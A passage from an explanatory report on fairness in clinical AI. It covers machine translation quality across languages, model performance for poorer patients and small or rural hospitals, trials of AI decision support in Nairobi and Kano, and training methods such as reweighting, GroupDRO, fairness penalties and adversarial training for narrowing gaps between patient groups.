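AI translation comes closer to matching human interpreters in Spanish. Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, compared an app built at their own university with certified interpreters in scripted ear, nose and throat visits. They decided in advance to accept scores up to 0.3 points lower for the app on a five-point scale. The app met this standard for terminology (0.07 lower) and meaning (0.13 lower), but not for clarity (0.50 lower). They recommend it as a supplement where interpreters are scarce.

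These comparisons all assume that a professional translator is available. Martos and colleagues report that professional translations commonly take several days, and *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* reports that US patients who prefer a language other than English rarely get written instructions in time. Suppose professionals finish the instructions for 30 of every 100 families before they go home, and the other 70 leave with English instructions they can't read. The table uses the Seattle error rates to show how many families get a sound or a misleading version of a given passage.

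| Language | Professional for 30 families | AI for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 28 sound, 2 misleading | 93 sound, 7 misleading |
| Vietnamese | 26 sound, 4 misleading | 59 sound, 41 misleading |
| Chinese | 24 sound, 6 misleading | 48 sound, 52 misleading |
| Somali | 26 sound, 4 misleading | 8 sound, 92 misleading |

In Spanish, AI is clearly better unless a misleading passage does more than ten times as much harm as a sound one does good. In Vietnamese, AI gives 33 more families a sound passage and 37 more a misleading one, so it is better only if a misleading passage does at least slightly less harm than a sound one does good. In Chinese, the harm would have to be at most about half the good. In Somali, AI gives fewer families a sound passage and more a misleading one, even compared with leaving most families with nothing. If professionals could reach all 100 families in time,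 they would do better than AI in Vietnamese, Chinese and Somali, and equally well in Spanish.

The calculation assumes that an English sheet neither helps nor harms. In practice, a family may translate it with a free app at home, in which case the hospital's caution achieves little.

Relatives also often interpret for patients. Feinberg and colleagues say that informal interpreting compromises quality and safety, which is a reason to expect an app to do better than a relative in some languages, but neither they nor Singh and colleagues tested interpreting by relatives.

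A hospital can also have a person correct the AI's draft translation. Section 1557, the US ban on discrimination in health care, requires human review of machine translation when accuracy is essential. Correcting a draft should be faster than translating from scratch, but a Somali draft with serious errors in nine out of ten passages may save the translator no time.

### Languages with little or no testing

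Spanish is by far the best-tested language after English. Yang and colleagues translated their questions into 20 languages but tested models in only 12, leaving out Arabic, Bengali, Hindi, Indonesian, Malay, Russian, Thai and Urdu. The Hausa evidence comes from 12 questions, and the Amharic and Burmese evidence from 14 spoken passages each. If an app made no errors in 14 passages, its true error rate could still be as high as 22%.

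Evidence is scarcest on consultations. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* notes that nobody has rigorously assessed AI scribes outside English, and that Arabic, with its many dialects, is a particular gap. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* found no earlier published study of scribes in multilingual clinics. A hospital that serves Somali or Burmese speakers will therefore have to run its own test, with bilingual clinicians or translators grading the results.

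## Disadvantaged areas and under-resourced clinics

To test how well software works for its own patients, a hospital needs staff, data and enough ill patients for a reliable result. Clinics in poor or remote areas are often short of all three, and the software may also work less well for their patients.

### Measuring disadvantage

Health records rarely contain a patient's income, so testers use substitutes.

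| Unit | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Area Deprivation Index (ADI) | Rank of a US neighbourhood of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, by income, education, work and housing | Gives everyone in the neighbourhood the same value |
| HOUSES index | Value, floor area, bedrooms and bathrooms of the patient's own home | Needs an address and public property records |
| Insurance type | Whether the patient has Medicaid | States set different eligibility rules |
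| Rural location | Whether the hospital lies outside a metropolitan area | Describes the hospital, not the patient |
| Critical access hospital | Fewer than 25 beds and at least 35 miles from the next hospital | Exists only in the United States |
| Country income group | National income per person | Hides differences within a country |

In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a review of 17 US studies, Razzano (2026) stresses that Medicaid and area deprivation are proxies for household income, not equivalents of it.

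Classifying people by the average deprivation of their area puts many of them in the wrong group. Suppose 600 of 1,000 residents are poor in a deprived neighbourhood, and 150 of 1,000 are poor in another. A tester who groups people by neighbourhood misclassifies 400 better-off people in the first and 150 poor people in the second, more than a quarter of everyone. If a system detects 60% of illness in poor people and 85% in others, and illness is equally common in both groups, its sensitivity is 70% in the deprived neighbourhood and 81% in the other. The tester would therefore measure a gap of 11 points, although the gap between poor people and others is 25 points.

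The choice of measure also changes who counts as poor. In *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues tested four models that use five years of health records to predict a dementia diagnosis in the following year. One of their two cohorts contained 3,041 people from one Minnesota county. Of these, 129 lived in the most deprived quarter of neighbourhoods nationally, 774 lived in the most deprived three-tenths of the state's neighbourhoods, and 652 had homes in the lowest quarter of the HOUSES index. The models generally made more errors for poorer people in both cohorts, but the size of the gap depended on the measure. When the researchers rebalanced the training data by one measure, the gap on another sometimes widened.

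### The Minnesota asthma study

The most cited study on this question is small, with a test set of 113 children. In 2022, Juhn and co-authors examined two models that predict whether a child with persistent asthma will have an attack within a year. Both models came from a Mayo Clinic primary care practice in Minnesota. The researchers tested them on children whose records were not used in training, and compared the poorest quarter on the HOUSES index with everyone else.

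The main measure was the balanced error rate, the average of the false negative rate and the false positive rate. A model that flagged children at random would score 50%. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| | Poorest quarter (15 children) | Other children (92) |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler model: attacks missed | 5 of 8 | 12 of 29 |
| Simpler model: false alarms | 3 of 7 | 23 of 63 |
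| Simpler model: balanced error rate | 53% | 39% |
| More complex model: attacks missed | 4 of 8 | 7 of 29 |
| More complex model: false alarms | 4 of 7 | 39 of 63 |
| More complex model: balanced error rate | 54% | 43% |

The simpler model's balanced error rate was 1.35 times as high in the poorest quarter of children as in the rest, and the more complex model's was 1.25 times as high. Neither model did better than chance for the poorest children. Most of the gap came from missed attacks.

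The result depends on eight children. If the simpler model had flagged two more of them, its balanced error rate in the poorest quarter would have been 40%, almost the same as for the other children. Juhn and co-authors call their findings preliminary.

They suspected that incomplete health records were the cause. In the data used to train the models, 41% of the poorest children had no record of how severe their asthma was, compared with 24% of the others. Smoking exposure was missing for 73% of the poorest children and 38% of the others. Records of routine check-ups were about equally complete in both groups. Razzano's review says that 41% of poorer children had missing records, but that figure refers only to asthma severity.

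Some information is missing because it depends on families supplying it online. At the same institution, 68% of the poorest families used the patient portal, compared with 92% of the best-off. In a clinical trial there, staff had an asthma control score for 99% of children whose families used the portal and 77% of the rest.

The link between missing records and errors remains unproven. The simpler model had the larger gap, yet none of its five inputs, which included earlier attacks and medication, was among the seven items whose completeness the researchers compared. Where those items were missing, other records may also have been incomplete, but the study did not test this.

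Other studies do not all find this pattern. *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data* reports that models for predicting childhood obesity did slightly better for children on Medicaid than for children overall. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a study of about 300 patients, found that a model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was more accurate for better-off patients, but found no significant gap for asthma and allergic rhinitis models. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate gap.

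### How a place can make a system worse

Disease patterns differ between places for reasons that health records may not contain. *Augmenting electronic health record data with social and environmental determinant of health* mapped asthma attacks among 6,656 adult patients of Penn Medicine, a Philadelphia health system, and found an area where the odds of an attack were about 40% higher. Health record data explained 34% of the geographical variation, and adding data on neighbourhood conditions raised this to 67%. A model limited to health records would therefore have lacked much of the information that distinguishes high-risk areas from low-risk ones.

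Models also carry over assumptions from the place where they were built. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes British heart risk calculators derived from the Framingham study. When researchers checked them in the UK, calibration varied between White, South Asian and Black patients. The later QRISK calculators include ethnicity and deprivation as inputs.

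Clinic equipment also affects how well these systems work. In 2020 Google researchers described an early example from Thailand, where nurses at 11 clinics photographed the retinas of people with diabetes and software checked the pictures for damage. The software rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because the room was not dark enough. Slow internet connections also delayed results. Accuracy figures may not reflect these rejections, because testers often leave out images that the software cannot grade. If a system detects 90% of disease in gradable images but rejects 21% of images, it finds only 71 of every 100 ill patients. The rest depend on someone referring them to a specialist, who may be far away.

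A system can look better than it is in a clinic whose patients arrive late. Advanced disease is easier to detect, so the clinic may measure a high sensitivity even though the system misses the early cases that treatment would help most. Zhao and colleagues write that doctors in low- and middle-income countries often record chronic diseases such as diabetes only once the disease is advanced. A model trained on those records learns to recognise the disease late.

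Finally, an alert helps patients only if someone acts on it. Razzano's review covered 17 studies that used AI to find patients with problems such as debt or unstable housing, and only one of them tested a service to help those patients.

### Who can test a tool locally

A model can pass external validation elsewhere and still work badly at a particular hospital. In a local test, the hospital runs the model on its own recent patients, compares the scores with their outcomes, and repeats the comparison for each patient group at the threshold it plans to use. It can also run the model in "shadow mode", which calculates scores for current patients without showing the scores to anyone.

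US hospitals vary in how thoroughly they test their predictive models. Among hospitals that used such models in 2023, 61% had checked them for accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive, and 44% had checked them for bias, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. Chang and colleagues, who used the same annual survey, report 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias in 2023. Their figures are probably higher because they include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. The shares that had tested all or most of their models were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. By 2024, the share that had tested all or most for accuracy was 71%.

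None of these figures covers hospitals that have no predictive AI to test, and those hospitals are not a random selection.

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Rural | 56% |
| Urban | 81% |
| Critical access | 50% |
| Other than critical access | 80% |
| Independent | 37% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% |

Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals serving areas of high social disadvantage were also less likely to use predictive models. Among hospitals that did, those with the expertise to build their own models were more likely to run local tests. Chang and colleagues found more local testing in larger, urban and system-owned hospitals. This pattern suggests that small, rural and independent hospitals most often lack the staff to test models, though the surveys did not count data scientists. Fierce Healthcare reports that Paige Nong, who led the study Healthcare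 Dive covered, and her co-authors warn of a "rich-get-richer" effect.

Small hospitals also have few patients, a problem that extra staff would not solve. Suppose a critical access hospital admits 1,000 patients a year and 40 of them (4%) develop sepsis. If a model flags 60% of those with sepsis, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends about 15 points either way. Detecting a gap between 80% and 70% sensitivity would require 290 patients with sepsis in each group, which would take the hospital more than 14 years to collect even if the two groups were the same size. Small hospitals can realistically test for such gaps only by pooling their results.

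### Trials in Nairobi

The largest live tests in poorer countries took place at Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, at set points in the visit. It then shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but makes every decision.

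*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic had an AI decision support tool. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

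OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The raters often disagreed about whether a note contained an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

The tool made little difference in its first month, when clinicians with and without it left a similar share of visits, 35% to 40%, with an unresolved red signal. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a champion in each clinic and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 13% afterwards. The 13% reduction therefore reflects the combined effect of the software and the coaching.

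In a later trial designed to measure patients' health, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
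|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital stays | 14 | 17 |

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another had 90 and 585. If outcomes differ between clinics, the raw comparison mixes that difference with the tool's effect. The adjusted result was not significant either, with an interval from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest.

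Clinical officers with the tool wrote better notes, and reviewers were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. But clinical officers fully followed only 19.5% of those alerts and ignored 23%. The trial offered them no incentives to follow the alerts.

Two weeks may also be too short to show some benefits. In a Michigan Public (2026) report, a clinical officer named Njeri said the tool had caught a child's condition she would have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. If such a child had gone home undiagnosed and fallen seriously ill months later, the trial would not have counted that as a failure.

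### When doctors examine the same patients

Notes are a questionable basis for evaluating care, because a reviewer cannot see a symptom that nobody wrote down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. There, 21 community health workers interviewed 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each, which they could revise after a language model commented on it. A doctor then examined and treated each patient independently, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The ratings cover only 491 patients because of an early error in the software that ordered the plans. Many patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection or anaemia.

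Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the model's comments, and most said the comments helped. Academic doctors who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The revised plans included fewer malaria tests that would have been negative, but more negative tests for the other two conditions. They did not detect significantly more disease.

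The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. The workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. Human review is a common safeguard for clinical AI, but these workers had less training than the task required.

Missing information explained only part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but the better advice closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. The study cannot show any effect on health because the doctors treated every patient.

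The Nigerian result is a reason for caution about the error reductions Korom and colleagues reported, since their raters also saw only notes. Neither country's results transfer easily to a rural public clinic. Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and already audited its clinicians' work. Agweyu and colleagues point out that a clinic with weaker care has more room to improve. But such a clinic may lack the computers and supervision that the tool depends on.

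### Deploying a weaker tool or withholding a useful one

A hospital can harm patients by installing a tool that works badly for them, or by rejecting one that works less well there than elsewhere but would still improve on their current care. The second harm is harder to see because nobody records the cases the rejected tool would have found.

Suppose a tool detects 90% of cases of a disease in a city hospital but only 75% in a rural clinic, where its specificity is 80%. The clinic's nurse detects 50%, with a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 rural patients, 100 of them ill, the tool finds 75 cases and raises 180 false alarms, while the nurse finds 50 and raises 90. The tool finds 25 more cases, with 3.6 extra false alarms for each. A clinic that acts on a 10% risk of disease accepts up to nine false alarms per extra case, so it should prefer the tool despite the 15-point gap in detection between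 city and countryside. A clinic that acts only at a 25% risk accepts up to three, so it should prefer the nurse.

The answer also changes if specialists are scarce. Suppose the nearest specialist can see only 100 of the referred patients, in order of arrival. The nurse refers 140 people, of whom 50 are ill, so the specialist sees about 36 ill patients. The tool refers 255, of whom 75 are ill, so the specialist sees about 29, and the more sensitive tool leads to fewer diagnoses. Seeing patients in order of risk score might reverse this, but only if the scores rank local patients well. Referral capacity is a practical concern in Kano, where health workers said they would normally have referred 77% of the study's patients to a doctor.

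The case against withholding clinical AI is strongest where existing care is poor. Agweyu and colleagues report that sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. They also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had reached the health system. Running costs can also be low. The language model in the Nairobi trial cost $0.04 per patient, less than the $0.15 per patient saved on antibiotics, though this excludes the cost of the electronic records and of supporting staff.

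In the United States, the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that a lack of predictive tools can become a gap in care at rural and independent hospitals. Whether it does depends on how well the tools work. The first Epic Sepsis Model flagged only a third of sepsis cases and raised mostly false alarms, so a rural hospital without it probably missed little benefit.

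Clinics may be able to limit both errors by testing a tool in stages, as Penda did. Penda's staff first reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from an early version and found no unsafe advice. They then gave the new version to half of the clinicians and ran it in shadow mode for the rest, to compare the two groups. A clinic can stop at any stage if the tool does worse than the clinic's current care or falls below a minimum set in advance.

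A clinic with paper records and no quality team could not run a fairness test alone. A health ministry or a regional network could run one for many clinics at once, and the combined data would also include enough ill patients to detect a moderate difference between groups.

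## Reducing gaps through training data and training methods

A developer who finds a gap between groups can train the model differently. Obermeyer and colleagues did this by changing the label the model was trained to predict. Most other methods keep the label and change which patients the model learns from, how much weight each patient gets in training, or what information the model can use to predict.

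### Why standard training neglects a small group

Training adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Standard training minimises the average loss over all patients, so a group that makes up 5% of the data has little influence on the result.

Suppose a developer trains a model on photographs of skin lesions from 9,500 patients with light skin (group A) and 500 with dark skin (group B). The model can learn one of two rules. Rule 1 relies on redness, which is easy to see on light skin, and it is wrong for 10% of group A and 40% of group B. Rule 2 relies on texture and is wrong for 15% of group A and 10% of group B.

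| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in group A | 950 | 1,425 |
| Errors in group B | 200 | 50 |
| All errors | 1,150 | 1,475 |
| All errors, with each group B error counted 19 times | 4,750 | 2,375 |

Standard training chooses rule 1, which makes fewer errors overall. Reweighting multiplies the loss of each group B patient, here by 19, so that both groups count equally. Training then chooses rule 2, as it would with any weight above about 3.2. Resampling has the same aim, but it shows the model group B's images more often instead of changing their weight.

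In this example, reweighting leads to 150 fewer errors in group B but 475 more in group A, because the same rule has to serve everyone.

Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification*, saw a similar pattern when they adapted eight models that link images to text to classify skin lesions. Standard training raised the AUROC of all eight but widened the largest sensitivity gap between age and sex groups in seven. Women aged 40 or under were affected most in the four models examined by group. These women supplied 10.5% of the images, and only 6.3% of their images showed a malignant lesion, so the whole collection had about 66 malignant images from this group.

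Reweighting cannot add information, since counting 500 patients 19 times still gives the model data on only 500 patients. It can also lose its effect in a large neural network that has memorised its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group and multiplying it by 19 changes little.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) sets the weights by how badly the model is doing in each group, whatever the group's size. Its objective is to find the model that minimises

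max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*)

After each batch of images, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of its loss. If two groups start with equal weights and have constant losses of 0.3 and 0.9, a step size of 1 gives the second group 65% of the weight after one batch and 77% after two. A small group gets no extra weight if the model already serves it well, but a group whose loss is high because its labels are wrong gets much more, so training focuses on fitting those errors.

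### Collecting or generating more images

Collecting more data from the neglected group has the same effect as reweighting and also adds information. In the example, standard training would switch to rule 2 if the developer had about 1,580 patients from group B instead of 500. The new patients would also add new lesions to the training data, so the model might learn a better rule than either of these. But if group B makes up 5% of a hospital's patients, the hospital would have to see about 21,700 more people to find the additional patients, or recruit at clinics where the group is more common.

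*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* cites research in which models often did worse for groups with fewer training images. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested adding whole data sources when training intensive care models. It found no considerable trade-off between overall and subgroup accuracy, whereas reweighting in the skin example improved results for one group but worsened them for the other.

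More data will not help if doctors underdiagnose group B, because further records from the same doctors contain the same mistake.

Where real images are scarce, developers can train a generator, a model that produces artificial images on request, and add its output to the training set. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) uses this approach with synthetic X-rays that the developer can control in fine detail. A developer could request several hundred X-rays of a collapsed lung in young women. But the generator also learns from real images. If few of those show collapsed lungs in young women, it may draw the finding as it looks in older men, and the developer cannot tell from the synthetic images whether they are accurate.

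### Fairness penalties and adversarial training

A fairness penalty adds the gap between groups to the quantity that training minimises:

average loss + λ × gap

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much a gap matters compared with accuracy. Suppose the skin model could also learn rule 3, which is wrong for 40% of each group. The table uses error rates as the loss.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
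|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate in group A | 10% | 15% | 40% |
| Error rate in group B | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Average error rate | 11.5% | 14.75% | 40% |
| Gap | 30 points | 5 points | 0 |
| Total with λ = 1 | 41.5 | 19.75 | 40 |
| Total with λ = 10 | 311.5 | 64.75 | 40 |

A light penalty leads to rule 2 and a heavy one to rule 3, which is the worst of the three for patients. GroupDRO would never select rule 3 over rule 2, because it minimizes the worst group's error (15% under rule 2, 40% under rule 3) regardless of the gap between groups.

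Adversarial training aims to remove information about the patient's group from the model's internal features. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict each patient's group from those features. The main model learns to predict the disease while making the adversary's predictions fail. If they do fail, the main model cannot use the group as a shortcut.

Adversarial training can remove too much information. If a disease is more common in older people, features that reveal the disease also reveal something about age, so removing all information about age removes some information about the disease. A conditional version therefore has the adversary predict the group separately among patients with the disease and patients without it. The model can then still use the fact that the disease is more common in one group.

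### Early comparisons with standard training

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, from 2022, compared nine methods with balanced training, meaning standard training on data resampled so that all groups are equally large. It covered three labels on X-rays from Boston and Stanford. None of the nine did significantly better than balanced training for the worst-served group. Two methods that give more weight to misclassified patients seemed to produce worse models with poorer calibration.

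Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, extended the comparison to eleven training methods, including standard training, and ten medical image datasets, training more than 7,000 models. None of the other methods significantly beat standard training, whether the test images came from the same source as the training images or a different one. The most consistent performer, SWAD, averages many versions of the model from different moments in training and uses no information about patient groups. It improved results for all groups but sometimes widened the gap between them.

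This result is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems. Some of the ten collections were very small, including one with 110 brain scans, and the statistical test compared the methods' rankings, so it ignored the size of any improvement. Zong and colleagues suggest that the result also arose because each method targets one cause of a gap, such as a shortage of images, while real collections combine several.

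The same study found an easier remedy that doesn't require changing the training method. Training produces many candidate models, with different settings and stopping points, and developers usually keep the one with the best overall result. When Zong and colleagues instead chose the model with the highest AUROC for the worst-served group, performance for that group was significantly better and overall AUROC was not significantly lower.

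Later results also suggest that differences between methods are often no larger than the noise. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), the gap between groups on one collection of skin images ranged from 3.0 to 6.2 points across 14 columns of results, with margins of error from 0.9 to 3.7 points.

### Levelling down

Moving from rule 1 to rule 3 is levelling down. The gap disappears only because errors in group A rise from 950 to 3,800, while errors in group B stay at 200. *OxEnsemble* (2025), which proposes combining several models when medical data are scarce, warns that levelling down can have fatal consequences and may not meet legal standards of fairness.

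The 2022 X-ray comparison found this effect, or a worse one, in all three penalty methods it examined closely. As the researchers raised λ, the gaps in sensitivity and specificity between ethnic groups shrank to zero. No group improved on any measure without a matching loss on another. AUROC fell sharply, and calibration worsened.

How often this happens in practice is less clear. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested fairness methods on tasks outside medicine. The true positive rate fell by a large amount for the better-served group in 25% to 63% of tasks and rose by a large amount for the worse-served group in 22% to 88%. Many of these cases are therefore probably trades between groups, like the move from rule 1 to rule 2, rather than strict levelling down. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026), also outside medicine, examined penalties in three tasks. In all three, the penalty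 led to models that were not Pareto efficient, meaning that another available model would have given at least one group better results without making any other group's worse.

One reply is to accept only changes that leave no group worse off. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) measures how much each group gains over a baseline model, relative to how much it could gain, and maximises the smallest relative gain. The baseline gives every group a gain of zero, so if it is among the models training can choose, the best available minimum cannot be negative and no group ends up worse off. This guarantee applies to the loss the method uses, and may not hold for a small group's loss on new patients.

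A ban on making any group worse off also protects any advantage a group already has. It would forbid switching from rule 1 to rule 2, although the switch would lower group B's error rate by 30 percentage points and raise group A's by five. There are arguments for and against the switch, because rule 2 also makes 325 more errors in total.

Zong and colleagues suggest choosing a fairness goal by whether patients compete for the same resource. In diagnosis, one patient's correct result does not prevent another's, so making group A's results worse helps nobody, and the developer should raise the worst group's performance. Intensive care beds are limited, so equal treatment is a sensible aim. If a model gives eight of ten beds to group A when the groups are equally ill and equally large, giving group A fewer beds leaves more for group B.

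### Fairness that does not transfer to a new hospital

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model that is fair in one hospital stays fair in another. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using six training methods, four labels and four ways of grouping patients, then tested the models on five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

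GroupDRO and adversarial training seemed to work in Boston. Standard models there missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Both methods closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC.

This does not necessarily contradict the earlier comparisons, because Zong and colleagues compared AUROC between groups, whereas Yang and colleagues compared missed disease at a threshold. A model can close a gap at the threshold by raising one group's scores, even if it ranks patients no better. The calibration results fit this explanation. For the "no finding" label, the models with the smallest gaps in missed disease tended to have the largest gaps in calibration error (a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race).

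If training raises group B's scores so that a true risk of 6% appears as 10%, a doctor who starts treatment at 10% will unknowingly treat group B patients at a true risk of 6%.

A model's AUROC in Boston predicted its AUROC at the new hospitals, but its fairness in Boston often did not predict its fairness there. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of label and patient grouping. In five of them, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the link was weak. But for fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98. A developer with data from only one hospital cannot tell whether a model's fairness will carry over to others.

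A model that is fair at one hospital can become less fair at another because the move affects patient groups differently. A standard model trained on Stanford's X-rays missed disease about equally often in women and men at Stanford, with a gap of 0.1 percentage points. On Boston's images, the miss rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, and the gap grew to 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model that would stay fair. Among models with a good AUROC, those whose features revealed least about patients' demographics had smaller gaps at new hospitals, on average, than those with the smallest gaps in Boston. Adversarial training did best of the six methods. This is the strongest evidence for adversarial training, but it is less certain than the published *p*-values suggest. The *p*-values are as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷, which a comparison across 42 settings could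 not produce, so the test probably counted repeated random samples of the same results as new data. Yang and colleagues also warn that removing demographic information is undesirable where it has a causal link to the disease, as sex does with breast cancer.

### New training methods in 2026

Many earlier methods handle one characteristic at a time and can widen gaps on another. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that instead puts all age, race and sex groups into one list. For each batch of images, it finds the group whose ill patients have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It then adds a penalty if the lowest-scoring ill patients in the first group rank below the highest-scoring healthy patients in the batch, and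 a matching penalty for the healthy patients in the second group.

Their penalty pushes ill and healthy patients apart, so it should be less prone to levelling down than one that only pulls two groups together. They tested it on 3,300 retinal maps, to detect glaucoma, and on 82,282 chest X-rays with three findings. Their measure of the gap is

1 − ½ × (lowest TPR ÷ highest TPR + lowest FPR ÷ highest FPR)

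The measure is 0 when all groups have the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate. If sensitivity ranges from 60% to 80% across groups and the false positive rate from 10% to 20%, it is 0.375. The table gives the measure's average over age, race and sex.

| Training method | Gap, retina | AUROC change, retina | Gap, X-rays | AUROC change, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
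| GroupDRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Adversarial | 0.290 | −0.008 | 0.154 | −0.010 |
| Extra weight on misclassified patients | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Kurian and colleagues | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

The new method had the smallest gap on both tasks and lost little AUROC, but its lead over the best competing methods was within the margin of error. On the X-rays, nearly all the methods did better than standard training. The measure treats a gap between false positive rates of 1% and 2% as equal to one between 20% and 40%. Kurian and colleagues did not measure calibration, and they tested each model on images from the same collection as its training images, so both problems that Yang and colleagues found could be present.

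*Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to adversarial training by giving the model the patient's characteristics. The skin example shows why this can help. A model given each patient's group could use rule 1 for group A and rule 2 for group B, with an error rate of 10% in both. The simplest way to do this is to train a separate model for each group, but group B's model would then have only 500 training patients.

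Xu and colleagues freeze a trained model that all patients share. A small second network uses the patient's age, sex and other recorded facts to calculate offsets, which are small changes to some of the shared model's internal numbers. They restrict the size and form of the offsets because a network that could change millions of numbers based on a few facts would memorise the training patients. On a public collection of skin images, the method's sensitivity was 4.1% higher than the strongest competitor's, with larger gains for underrepresented groups. The collection has only 2,298 images from 1,373 people, so those groups must be very small.

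The model needs these facts whenever a doctor uses it. Xu and colleagues handle gaps in the records by treating "missing" as its own category. Because the model uses age and sex, a US hospital would also have to review it for discrimination under Section 1557.

### Checking a claim about missed diagnoses

In August 2026, Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* publicised a method that it said closes the diagnostic gap for marginalised patients without reducing accuracy. Zhang and colleagues developed the method, CMAC-MMD, and published it in *npj Digital Medicine*. It adds a training penalty that grows as the distribution of the model's certainty scores differs more between patient groups. A certainty score measures how much better an image matches the correct diagnosis than the most plausible wrong one. The model needs to know patients' groups only during training.

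In the main result, for skin lesions, the new method reduced the largest difference in sensitivity between any two of six age and sex groups from 50 points with standard training to 26, and raised AUROC from 0.94 to 0.97. But older methods achieved most of this improvement. Simple reweighting reduced the difference to 28 points with the same AUROC, and conditional adversarial training reduced it to 27. The new method's advantage over reweighting was clearer on an average measure that includes false alarms (0.058 against 0.081).

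Zhang and colleagues also published the number of malignant lesions that each model missed.

| Group | Malignant lesions | Missed, standard training | Missed, CMAC-MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women up to 40 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Women 41–60 | 55 | 6 | 3 |
| Women over 60 | 67 | 12 | 9 |
| Men up to 40 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Men 41–60 | 66 | 10 | 9 |
| Men over 60 | 170 | 28 | 21 |

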